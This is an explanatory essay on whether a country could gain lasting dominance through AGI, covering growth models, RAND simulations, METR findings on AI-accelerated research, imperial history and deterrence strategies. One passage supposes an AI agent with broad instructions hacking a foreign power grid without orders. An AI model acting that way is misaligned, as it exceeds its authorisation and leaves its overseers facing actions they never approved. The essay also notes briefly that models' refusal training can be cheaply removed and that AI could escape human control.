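A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing faster, as Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

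If a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, with k as the constant, its output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, they don't trade with or copy each other, and k is 1/600 a year. At first, the leader grows at 10 percent a year and the others at 6.7 percent.

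| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Ratio | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 67 percent |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 86 percent |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 | 98 percent |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. After five years the leader's share has grown by only seven percentage points, so the others might not be alarmed. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. Davidson expects the others to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless it has taken resources they can't get back. His main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

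### Britain's share and America's

The leader in this example starts with more than half of world output, which it needs because the other countries could trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. The United States has about 25 percent, so in Davidson's model the rest of the world would outgrow it if every country got AGI at once.

He thinks an American lead in AI could raise that share above half, and uses Britain as his precedent. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, by his count, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. The calculation has to use the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying a 25 percent share by eight would give 200 percent. Multiplying the current ratio of 1:3 by eight gives 8:3, or 73 percent of world output.

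The eightfold figure is on the high side because it measures Britain's rise from around 1500, long before the steam engine. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show Britain's share rising from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870, a threefold increase. Tripling the American ratio would give 3:3, or exactly half, so whether the precedent takes the United States past the threshold depends on the starting date.

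Britain's lead also didn't last. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, and Germany's was about as large as Britain's by 1914. Both countries had copied British methods and then developed their own.

### Trade and copying

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would suffer too. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the total, and he thinks a short setback would be worth accepting for permanent dominance. But if output stayed that low, his formula implies that a leader starting with 20 units instead of 60 would take 30 years instead of ten to reach the point of explosive growth. To avoid that delay, it would have to rebuild its missing industries quickly or separate from its trading partners gradually.

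Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that followers can grow quickly by copying what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. If copying let the rest of the world in the table grow as fast as the leader, the ratio would stay at 1.5 however fast they both grew.

He expects American companies to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company could earn a great deal by using its AI to run, for example, German factories. The new robots would then be made in Germany. The US government could ban such deals, but it would give up revenue and might lose the customers to China.

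Kokotajlo is less confident that this would help Germany. In a discussion with Davidson, he pointed out that Europeans had also built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India. Davidson replied that the German government could tax the output, though he found the colonial comparison chilling. British India could not use its taxes that way, because Britain controlled its government. India had one of the world's largest railway networks by 1900, but this did not make it an industrial power, and it kept importing most of its locomotives from Britain.

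Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how quickly followers could copy the leader's products. Kokotajlo thinks engineers without advanced AI would take as long as ever to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replies that the followers' engineers would have AI to help them too. Either could be right, depending on how good the followers' AI is.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

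A single company would have a harder time. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and it has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. Its stock of factories and equipment would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time. Davidson originally thought this unlikely to happen soon after AGI, but later found it more plausible.

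### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson compares total output. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models why a gap between two blocs might widen or close. A decisive economic advantage exists when economic feedback keeps widening the leader's margin until the follower can no longer contest it. The model follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

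- **Q**, the quality of their AI.
- **D**, how widely they use it.
- **H**, their hardware.
- **Y**, their income per person.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two blocs are equal. The leader begins with a head start in the first three. Once that ends, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

- Q changes by λ₁Q + β × (the smaller of D and H)
- D changes by ρQ + λ₂D, with a brake if D is larger than H
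- H changes by μY + λ₃H

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close as the follower copies or invests. The other terms can keep the gap open because using AI widely yields lessons that improve it (β), better AI attracts more users (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

If there is plenty of hardware and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, the gaps in quality and use widen when:

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

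In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would halve every three and a half years if left alone (λ = −0.2), but β and ρ are both 0.9. Because βρ (0.81) is greater than λ² (0.04), even a small lead keeps growing. In another example, λ is −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so βρ (0.005) is less than λ² (0.0625) and the follower catches up. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the size of the initial lead affects only how quickly the gap becomes large.

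Hardware shortages slow the leader down, but they hold back the follower more if the leader is richer and can build new data centres faster.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. The table averages the results for economies where investment responds quickly and slowly.

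| Leader's head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 percent | 36 percent | 42 percent |
| 6 months | 21 percent | 30 percent | 49 percent |
| 12 months | 20 percent | 29 percent | 51 percent |
| 24 months | 21 percent | 19 percent | 60 percent |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely affected how often the follower caught up. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

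The 100-fold outcomes depend heavily on the assumption that λ₁ is positive, meaning that better AI helps its owner pull further ahead in AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic, and it was present in 96 percent of those outcomes. He drew λ₁ from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who gave a positive λ₁ only a 10 percent chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, instead of the 51 percent across all the simulations.

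Sytsma's upper limit for λ₁ also depends on a guess about copying. He assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards AI quality, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain after the follower copied what it could. If copying removed all of the gain, this calculation would give a λ₁ of zero.

A country can also be far richer than another without controlling it, as Sytsma acknowledges. Income per person in the United States was already more than 100 times Afghanistan's when the Taliban retook Kabul. Britain defeated China in 1842 although China's economy was several times larger. Economic dominance would pay for a great deal of military power, but the model leaves out war, alliances and trade. It also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and stays under control.

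### How early a follower has to act

Sytsma reran the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, this time with the follower adopting one of two countermeasures once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing power and the supplies it needs to build more. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap avoided, positive λ₁ | 100-fold gap avoided, negative λ₁ |
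|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Medium denial | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Strong denial | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Strong containment | 1 percent | 19 percent |

If AI progress speeds up further AI progress, even the strongest policy usually fails by this stage, delaying the 100-fold gap by little more than a year. Acting earlier raises its success rate to about 25 percent. If the leader depends on reinvesting its income, the follower has a much better chance. Only about 80 simulations covered this second case, so the estimates for it are rough.

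Few countries could carry out such a policy. A follower would need to control something the leader can't replace, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines. It would also have to use that leverage while the leader was only slightly ahead, when the threat would look least urgent and the follower's voters would see little reason to give up the trade.

### Whether a slight lead is enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a slight lead would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it might have little power over one just behind it.

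If the leader climbs one level a month and the follower stays three months behind, the gap is always three levels. With the same lag, it would grow to 15 levels only if the leader climbed five levels a month, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a rival might not stay behind. The most practical is that it could steal the leader's model. On a commonly used five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three, and only the top level would keep out a determined major power. The thief would still need the chips and skill to use the model. Rivals might also sabotage or attack the leader if they expected to fall permanently behind.

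An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could still open a large gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster this happened, the more likely people would be to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to want an explosion, but it doesn't show that a leading country that kept control would fail to dominate.

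### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Companies have reasons to describe their own progress favourably, so an outside assessment is more useful.

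The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises what they found:

- Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.
- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models.

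Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She adds that superintelligence would arrive within a year under a naive extrapolation in which each speed-up leads to a larger one.

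AI can speed up research without having the best ideas, but the work left to people then limits the gain. Suppose coding and running experiments take 60 percent of research time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. Work that took 100 days now takes 46, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 40 days of human work would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times. Reaching Kokotajlo's minimum of 10 would mean cutting the human part to less than 10 percent of the original time, and reaching 100 would mean less than 1 percent.

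It is unclear whether that limit will hold. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI may also take over more of the work that people still do, including choosing which ideas to try.

A doubling is far less than Kokotajlo assumed. If all technology advanced twice as fast, 30 years of industrial-era progress would still take 15 years. METR also measured only AI research, which may speed up more than other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the largest gains in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, which probably includes much of weapons research.

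The speed-up also doesn't show whether Sytsma's λ₁ is positive, because that depends on the gap between the two sides. If Chinese developers get similar help from their own models, both sides could speed up together. But a follower that stays four months behind while the pace doubles will be behind by an amount of progress that used to take eight months. The follower has to halve its delay each time the pace doubles to keep the gap in ability the same size.

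## What leading states do with an advantage

A country far enough ahead in AI to dominate others would still have to decide whether to do so, and its public statements are a poor guide to what it would decide. In 1784 the British Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", but over the next 65 years the East India Company conquered most of the subcontinent. Historians have attributed such expansion to temptation, fear of rivals, agents who acted without orders, and trade that came to need protection.

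### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers listed the means of winning as faster innovation, more infrastructure and less regulation at home, along with technology exports. An order that President Trump signed in July 2025 set up a programme to help companies sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software, backed by public loans and guarantees. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Japan, South Korea and Britain were early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

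China's government says that it respects other countries' sovereignty, opposes exclusive blocs and wants poorer countries to have access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Since 2017 the government has also aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Neither government says it wants to rule anyone. Both want other countries to build on their technology.

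### The temptation to use power

In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick argues that a technological advantage tempts its owner to use it, especially when a weaker society disappoints a stronger one, for example by practising another religion, threatening its neighbours or withholding valuable resources. He also cites the historian Michael Adas, who argued that Westerners took their better machines as proof that they were better people.

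Two American voyages to Japan seem to fit. In 1846 Commodore James Biddle arrived with two sailing ships and asked for trade. The Japanese refused, and he left. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry came with four warships, two of them steamers, and would not leave until officials had accepted a letter from the president. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and got a treaty. One American grievance was that Japan mistreated shipwrecked sailors.

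But American aims had also changed by 1853. The United States had acquired California in 1848, and its ships now needed coal on the way to China. Biddle had also been under orders to avoid hostility. The comparison therefore can't show that having steamers made the United States want to use them.

Headrick himself notes that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Only the United States had them for the first four of those years, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Perry faced no comparable danger. How tempted a state is to use an advantage seems to depend heavily on what it risks by doing so.

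By that standard, hacking resembles a gunboat more than a nuclear bomb, because it is cheap, easy to deny and unlikely to bring massive retaliation. A state that pulled ahead in AI would probably use its lead first for spying, sabotage and economic pressure. Trying to disarm China or Russia would be far more dangerous, so even a government willing to do those things might not attempt it.

### Fear of a rival

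In 1879 and 1881 the rulers of Douala, on the coast of what is now Cameroon, wrote to ask for British protection. Britain did nothing until it learned that other powers were interested, then sent a consul, Edward Hewett, to sign treaties. He arrived in July 1884, five days after a German envoy had raised Germany's flag there. Britain had valuable trade at Douala throughout, so the interest of rival powers best explains why it acted when it did.

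Gallagher and Robinson give an earlier example of the same attitude. In 1845 the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, wrote that Britain would not be indifferent if another power took a protectorate over Pacific islands that Britain had declined.

Fear of rivals can explain why a second country joined the Scramble for Africa, but not why the first one started. At home, Bismarck, the German chancellor, faced an election in 1884 and pressure from Hamburg merchants who traded in Cameroon. Countries that feared their rivals could also negotiate instead of racing. Britain and France settled many African borders by treaty, as they did around Siam.

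American officials use a similar argument to defend chip sales to the Gulf states, which they say would otherwise buy from Huawei. But Britain lost the whole territory when it reached Douala second, while a supplier that enters an AI market second may lose only some sales, since a country can buy from American and Chinese suppliers at once or switch later.

Fear has more force if governments expect the first to build artificial general intelligence to dominate the rest permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a simple game, in which higher numbers are better for the state making the choice:

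| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 to allow for accidents and war. This makes the race worse for both states, but each still races, because it would get 0 by holding back while its rival raced.

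A state has reason to hold back only if racing alone looks worse than mutual restraint. Suppose a state that races alone has a 30 percent chance of a disaster worth 0. Its expected result falls from 4 to 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so this calculation is only an illustration. But it shows why governments that believe AI could escape their control have more reason to cooperate than governments that fear only each other.

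### Expansion without orders

General Charles Napier conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, without approval from London. He provoked a war with its rulers in 1843 and beat them, and the governor-general of India annexed the country. Ministers in London disapproved but kept it. William Gladstone, who joined the cabinet that year, later explained that giving Sind up would have done more harm than keeping it.

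The political scientist Anderson (2024), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, describes this as a two-step process in which agents at the edge of an empire take land without permission and their leaders then decide whether to keep it. By his count, nearly a quarter of great powers' seizures of territory by force or threat since the nineteenth century happened this way. He finds that it happens when leaders have little control over their agents and see little geopolitical risk in keeping the land.

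Anderson devotes a chapter to German East Africa, where both conditions held. In late 1884 Carl Peters, a young adventurer, collected treaties from local rulers in what is now Tanzania. The German government had told him to expect no protection. When Peters came home with the treaties, Bismarck changed his mind and gave Peters's company an imperial charter in February 1885. The sultan of Zanzibar claimed the same land but gave way when German warships appeared that summer.

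Although nearly a quarter of these acquisitions were inadvertent, leaders authorised the rest. Even the inadvertent ones needed a decision at the second step, and agents could guess what their superiors would forgive. The cases of Napier and Peters show that a government can expand without a plan, but they do not show that it can expand against its will.

Governments now learn within minutes what their agents are doing if the agents tell them, but in a cyber operation the agents may not. An intelligence unit, a contractor or an AI agent with broad instructions might break into a foreign power grid without being told to. Its government would then have to choose between giving up the access and secretly keeping it. Ministers could find the access easier to keep than Sind, because the other country might never notice the intrusion.

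### Trade without rule

Britain often preferred to trade with a region without ruling it. According to Gallagher and Robinson, no more than a sixth of the credit Britain had built up abroad by 1880 was in its formal empire, and the empire never bought much more than a third of British exports. They argued that Britain used its power when a region's politics failed to provide safe conditions for trade or strategy and the region was too weak to resist. Once a cooperative government was in place, Britain could relax its control.

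The British first controlled Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, informally. In 1851 the navy attacked the town, drove out its ruler and installed another, who agreed to end the slave trade and protect British merchants. This arrangement did not give the British the security they wanted, and they also worried about France. In 1861 Britain threatened to bombard Lagos again unless the new ruler's son gave up the town, and then annexed it.

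This theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. A historian can say that informal means failed wherever Britain annexed territory and worked everywhere else. Gallagher and Robinson reduce the problem by listing factors to check, including the territory's value, the strength of its government, its rulers' willingness to cooperate and how much freedom European rivals allowed Britain. But they do not say how much each factor matters, so a historian can still choose the explanation after learning what happened.

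Their theory nevertheless fits current American and Chinese policy better than the others do. A country that sells AI abroad can earn money and gain influence without governing its customers. If the theory is right, a leading state would be most likely to use force against a weak country that had something valuable, such as minerals or data-centre sites, and stopped offering acceptable terms.

### Did the British Empire pay?

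*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), by the economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback, uses the accounts of 482 British companies to compare profits at home, in the empire and in foreign countries between 1860 and 1912. Companies working in the empire did very well until about the mid-1880s, but then lost their advantage, and investors could often do as well or better at home. Much of the Scramble for Africa therefore came after the best returns had ended.

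Davis and Huttenback also found that British taxpayers bore most of the cost of defending the empire, while self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia contributed little. The shareholders in imperial companies were disproportionately wealthy Londoners, but the taxes fell more heavily on the middle class. They concluded that Britain as a whole did not gain from the empire, although some investors did.

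The historian Avner Offer replied in 1993 that Britain would have needed a large navy even without the empire. Britain's defence burden as a share of national income was similar to that of France or Germany. The empire also sent more than two million soldiers to help Britain in the First World War, a benefit that company accounts don't include. Neither side of this debate measured the harm to the people the empire ruled.

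Offer's objections weaken the claim that the empire wasted money, but they do less to weaken the finding about who gained and who paid. That finding explains how a policy can survive even if it loses the country money. The American export programme could work the same way on a small scale, since companies would keep the profits from a foreign data centre while taxpayers covered part of the loss if the buyer defaulted. But selling AI doesn't require a garrison, so the cost should be far smaller unless the government decides it has to protect the data centres.

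### Are AI companies like chartered companies?

European governments often left expansion to chartered companies, private firms with official permission to trade in a region and sometimes to govern it. One was the British South Africa Company, founded by Cecil Rhodes. In 1888 Rhodes's agents got a mining concession from Lobengula, the Ndebele king, in what is now Zimbabwe. The missionary who interpreted for them reported that they had promised to bring no more than ten white men to dig, but the written concession left this out. Rhodes used the concession to get a royal charter for the company in 1889 and sent in settlers and armed police the next year. The company conquered the kingdom with Maxim guns in 1893, but it paid its shareholders no dividend until 1924.

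AI companies resemble these firms in some ways. They raise private money for ventures that governments regard as national projects, negotiate directly with foreign rulers and know far more about their business than the officials who supervise them. The state may also have to rescue them. In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million to keep it from bankruptcy, and in return took some control over how the company governed India. If the American government guaranteed an AI company's debts, it could demand some control over the company in return.

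Foreigners may also see a company as part of its state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. The writers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power, although DeepMind was a commercial laboratory in London. A rival government could therefore respond to a company's breakthrough as if the US government had planned it.

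Colonial chartered companies had coercive powers that no AI company has. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men, along with its own courts and taxes. Governments also gave chartered companies monopolies, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The East India Company earned much of its income from Bengal's land taxes, so conquest paid for itself, while AI companies earn theirs from customers who can leave.

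An AI company is also within its government's reach. After Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. London could dismiss a governor-general, but news of his actions took weeks or months to arrive. A government taking over a company's capabilities may now be a greater danger than a company dragging its government into an empire.

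### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Some people who want the United States to win the AI race expect it to be generous afterwards. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. China would accept limits on AI, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. China would have to rely on that promise at a time when it could no longer enforce it.

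Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under their strategy, which they call restraint, the country would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI made that easy. The strategy is meant to protect the United States, because a rival that feared for its survival might attack first. The promise would have to be a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the country that made it.

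Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The *power shift* problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might have little effect later. A fine worth a tenth of today's economy would matter much less if AI had made the economy ten times larger, and other countries could no longer punish the United States if it did not need them. The *type shift* problem is that intentions change. Voters may elect a different president, or the same president may want more after discovering how much is possible.

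Britain's occupation of Egypt shows the second difficulty. After 1882, British governments promised dozens of times to leave, and some ministers meant it. But later governments valued the Suez Canal more than the promise, and the last troops stayed until 1956.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show which kinds of disincentive could help. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by using its advantage against a rival.

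- If breaking its promise costs 30, it still gains 70, so it breaks the promise.
- If breaking the promise costs 120, it would lose 20, so it keeps the promise.
- If it pays 30 in advance whatever it does later, the choice is between 100 − 30 and 0 − 30. It is still 100 better off breaking the promise.

An advance payment therefore does not change what the leader will do. It does not reveal the leader's intentions either, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to pay for the time it needs. The table lists the four kinds of costly signal that Patell and Guest consider.

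| Signal | Example | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise to respect sovereignty | Only if it breaks the promise | Dominance may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Mobilising troops | At once, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Maintaining a base abroad | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive leader would pay too |
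| Reducible cost | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | At once, but it recovers them by keeping the promise | The assets may be worth too little |

### Measures that might bind a leader

American law already gives Congress some say over war, and Patell and Guest suggest strengthening it to make it harder for a president to strike alone. The wording would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours, while one earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Presidents can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress, and Patell and Guest would tighten that rule.

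They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A model that reliably refused to help overthrow a foreign government would be a stronger guarantee than a president's word. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the training. A rival state would also have to check the models it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that followed its specification might help invent a weapon that people could then use without it.

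Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at once.

Another proposal would build limits into the weapons. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its location, which is much easier than determining who had started a war. The limit would reassure the rival only if it covered most of the arsenal and the rival could verify that nobody had removed it.

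A punishment could also be automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed United Nations sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China. But Iran was much weaker than the countries punishing it. Nobody has tested such a rule on the strongest state, which would have to help create it and then not interfere with it.

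Washington is unlikely to accept any of these stronger measures soon. Patell and Guest think weaker ones might be enough, because a rival would be unsure whether AI could give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States would get it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy others.

A calculation shows why this uncertainty helps. Suppose a rival thinks losing its independence would be five times as bad as fighting a war now, and that a war would certainly stop the American project. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 20 percent. If it gives the three questions probabilities of 50, 60 and 80 percent, the overall chance is 24 percent and it attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States would probably break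 its promise.

### Why a rival might strike first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to rely on sabotage instead of promises. They argue that no major power would let another build superintelligence alone, so each would threaten to disable the other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

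In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM means stopping a dangerous project before it succeeds. They think this is practical because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground, companies' security is weak and the chip supply chain is fragile.

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the clearest limit at AI systems that design their successors without human help. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate only if the other side carried on. They would also negotiate and inspect each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this sabotage self-defence because they see trying to dominate the world through superintelligence as the real aggression, but a government whose data centres had been destroyed might disagree.

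### Why an attack is still unlikely

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the MAIM argument into three steps. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives these rough probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has happened:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: 70 percent.
2. China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months: 60 percent.
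3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60 percent.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the more frightening result. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and his second step covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, though he thinks the milder methods are much more likely.

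Delaney also lists reasons why China might not attack. It would have to expect fierce retaliation. It might believe it could catch up, or steal the leading model, before an American lead became decisive. And AI progress is gradual, so there may never be a day when attacking is clearly better than waiting another month.

Past nuclear programmes support his caution. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed a strike in 1969. Neither country attacked. Israel did bomb a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. States have been more willing to risk sabotage. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around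 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued its programme.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that war is unlikely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that leaders who are uncertain about AI might fear the worst and act early, or might decide not to gamble on a danger they can't measure. The risk of war grows if they come to believe in very powerful AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from this that telling policymakers the truth about AI could make war more likely, though leaving them ignorant also seems reckless.

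Some analysts propose making attacks less useful instead of threatening them. RAND researchers propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of sabotage. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. They could also alarm a rival, because a country that fortified its data centres might appear to be preparing to race.

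The leading state might also be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival's. The United States did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, but a government that expected a monopoly on AI to last might value it more highly. For now, the United States would have little to protect, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. It can also try to widen the gap by restricting China's access to chips, which is much less dangerous than bombing data centres.
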